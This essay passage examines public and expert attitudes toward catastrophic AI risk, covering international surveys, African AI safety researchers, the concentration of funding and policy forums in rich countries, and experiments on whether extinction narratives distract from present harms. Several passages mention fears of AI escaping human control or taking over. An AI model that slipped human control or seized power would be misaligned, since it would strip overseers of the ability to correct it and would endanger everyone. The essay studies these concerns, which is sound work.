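Concern about AI can be higher in richer countries even though it is higher among less educated people within many of them. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *Concern and excitement about AI*, found that in about half of the 25 countries surveyed, people with less education were more likely to be mainly concerned.

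Newer surveys also find more pessimism about AI in rich countries. In September 2026, Gallup found more positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of 37 countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). But people in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). Pew also found that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to cut jobs (Southern, 2026, *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds*).

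Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies trust AI more than people in richer ones, even after adjusting for age and schooling. But attitudes there can change quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* shows that nervousness about AI rose by 14 percentage points in India between 2024 and 2025, the sharpest rise in any country surveyed.

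The British firm Public First came closer to asking about catastrophe in the Global South when it polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Nigeria, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. According to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, and many respondents described AI "taking control". Nigerians were the most optimistic about AI's effect on society, and Americans and Canadians the most pessimistic. These results don't show how many Nigerians fear losing control of AI, because a fear that is common across the 15 countries may be rare in some of them.

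### Global South authors who take the risk seriously

Some African researchers worry about catastrophic AI risk and object to treating it as a matter for other people. Cecil Abungu leads the ILINA Program in Nairobi, which trains Africans to work on AI safety. *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) calls it a well-grounded concern that highly capable AI could pursue goals at odds with human values and do serious damage worldwide. They complain that research on preventing this has focused on the United States, China and Europe, as if other countries could play only a marginal part.

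They argue that countries such as India and Singapore could have real influence. Three of their four reasons concern how companies build and use advanced models, and the fourth is that poorer countries have shaped international rules before. For example, a country with hundreds of millions of users could require safety tests before a company sells a model there. The argument is weaker for small countries, which a company could leave.

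*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, makes its case directly to those countries. The history of pandemics supports that case, since the places with the least say over a danger have often had the least protection from it. The African AI safety institute that Segun and colleagues want would be one way to act on the paper's advice.

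Opinion on catastrophic AI risk is divided in the Global South, just as it is in the North. Abungu worries about it, while *Humanity in the Age of AI*, by Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis, dismisses existential risk as ideology.

### Researchers, funders and governments

No public body counts AI safety researchers by country, sex or race, so most descriptions of the field rely on its best-known people and institutions. Most of these are in rich countries. The leading Western AI companies have their main offices in or near San Francisco and London. The funder Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

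AI safety researchers are privileged by any ordinary standard, but so are most people paid to think about AI. Crawford worked at Microsoft and Gebru at Google. To show that privileged people are especially likely to worry about catastrophic risk, critics would have to compare safety researchers with other AI researchers, including those who study bias.

AI researchers as a whole are less worried than the best-known safety advocates. Kestin and Soares cite a 2023 survey in which 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent. Some of the most privileged people in the industry reject the fear, including the billionaire investor Marc Andreessen, who compared it to a cult in 2023. Their views are evidence against the idea that privileged people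 worry because a catastrophe would reach them.

Policy discussions are also concentrated in rich countries. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions* lists the G7 and the OECD among the exclusive forums where they take place. It discusses two defences of this arrangement, that small groups agree faster and that only a few countries build the most advanced systems. These may be good reasons to start with a small group, but the arrangement gives people in excluded countries no say over a danger that others impose on them.

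Kenya was the only Global South country among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes that governments formed in November 2024. A year earlier, however, Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had joined richer countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Signing a declaration is easy for a government, but it shows that official concern extends beyond the rich countries.

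### Does fear of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics who think attention is scarce expect talk of extinction to make people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about present problems such as discrimination and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. Participants then rated their concern about various risks.

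Headlines about catastrophic risk made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms. Throughout, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe. Because participants were randomly assigned, this is good evidence that reading about one danger does not immediately reduce people's concern about the other.

The experiments can't show what months of such coverage would do, or how it affects the people who control budgets. A person can worry about both present and long-term risks, but foundations have limited money and legislatures have limited time. Hoes told the University of Zurich only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

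Researchers would have to follow grants, staff and bills over time to find out whether money or lawmaking shifts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of danger. It regulates software that screens job applicants or assesses benefit claims, and requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. But researchers can't tell from a single law what legislators would have done about discrimination if nobody had warned them of catastrophe.

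### What a motive can and cannot show

The danger of an AI catastrophe could be real even if everyone who fears it were rich and selfish. People who live below a dam have a selfish reason to worry that it will burst, but an engineer still has to inspect it for cracks. Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy.

Motives matter when people have to take somebody's word for something. If an AI executive describes tests that outsiders can't repeat, it is reasonable to ask what he gains by being believed, though the answer isn't obvious. Warnings may attract investors or favourable rules, as Lennard and Gebru suspect, but they may also bring restrictions and lawsuits. An executive who plays down the danger has a motive too. The best remedy is to give outside evaluators access so they can check the claims, whatever the motive behind them.

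Funders' interests can also distort research even when every published finding is true. Patrice Trouiller and colleagues found that only 16 of the 1,393 new drugs that reached the market between 1975 and 1999 were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis. Companies worked on conditions such as heart disease because patients in rich countries could pay for treatment, so diseases of the poor got far less research than the number of deaths would justify.

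Something similar could happen with AI. A funder who mainly fears a takeover by superintelligence may pay for good research on takeover and none on who would go hungry if payment systems failed. Readers would find many studies of one danger and few of the other, and might mistake the number of studies for the size of the risk. Critics can make this complaint without denying that a takeover is possible, and funders can respond by paying for the missing research.
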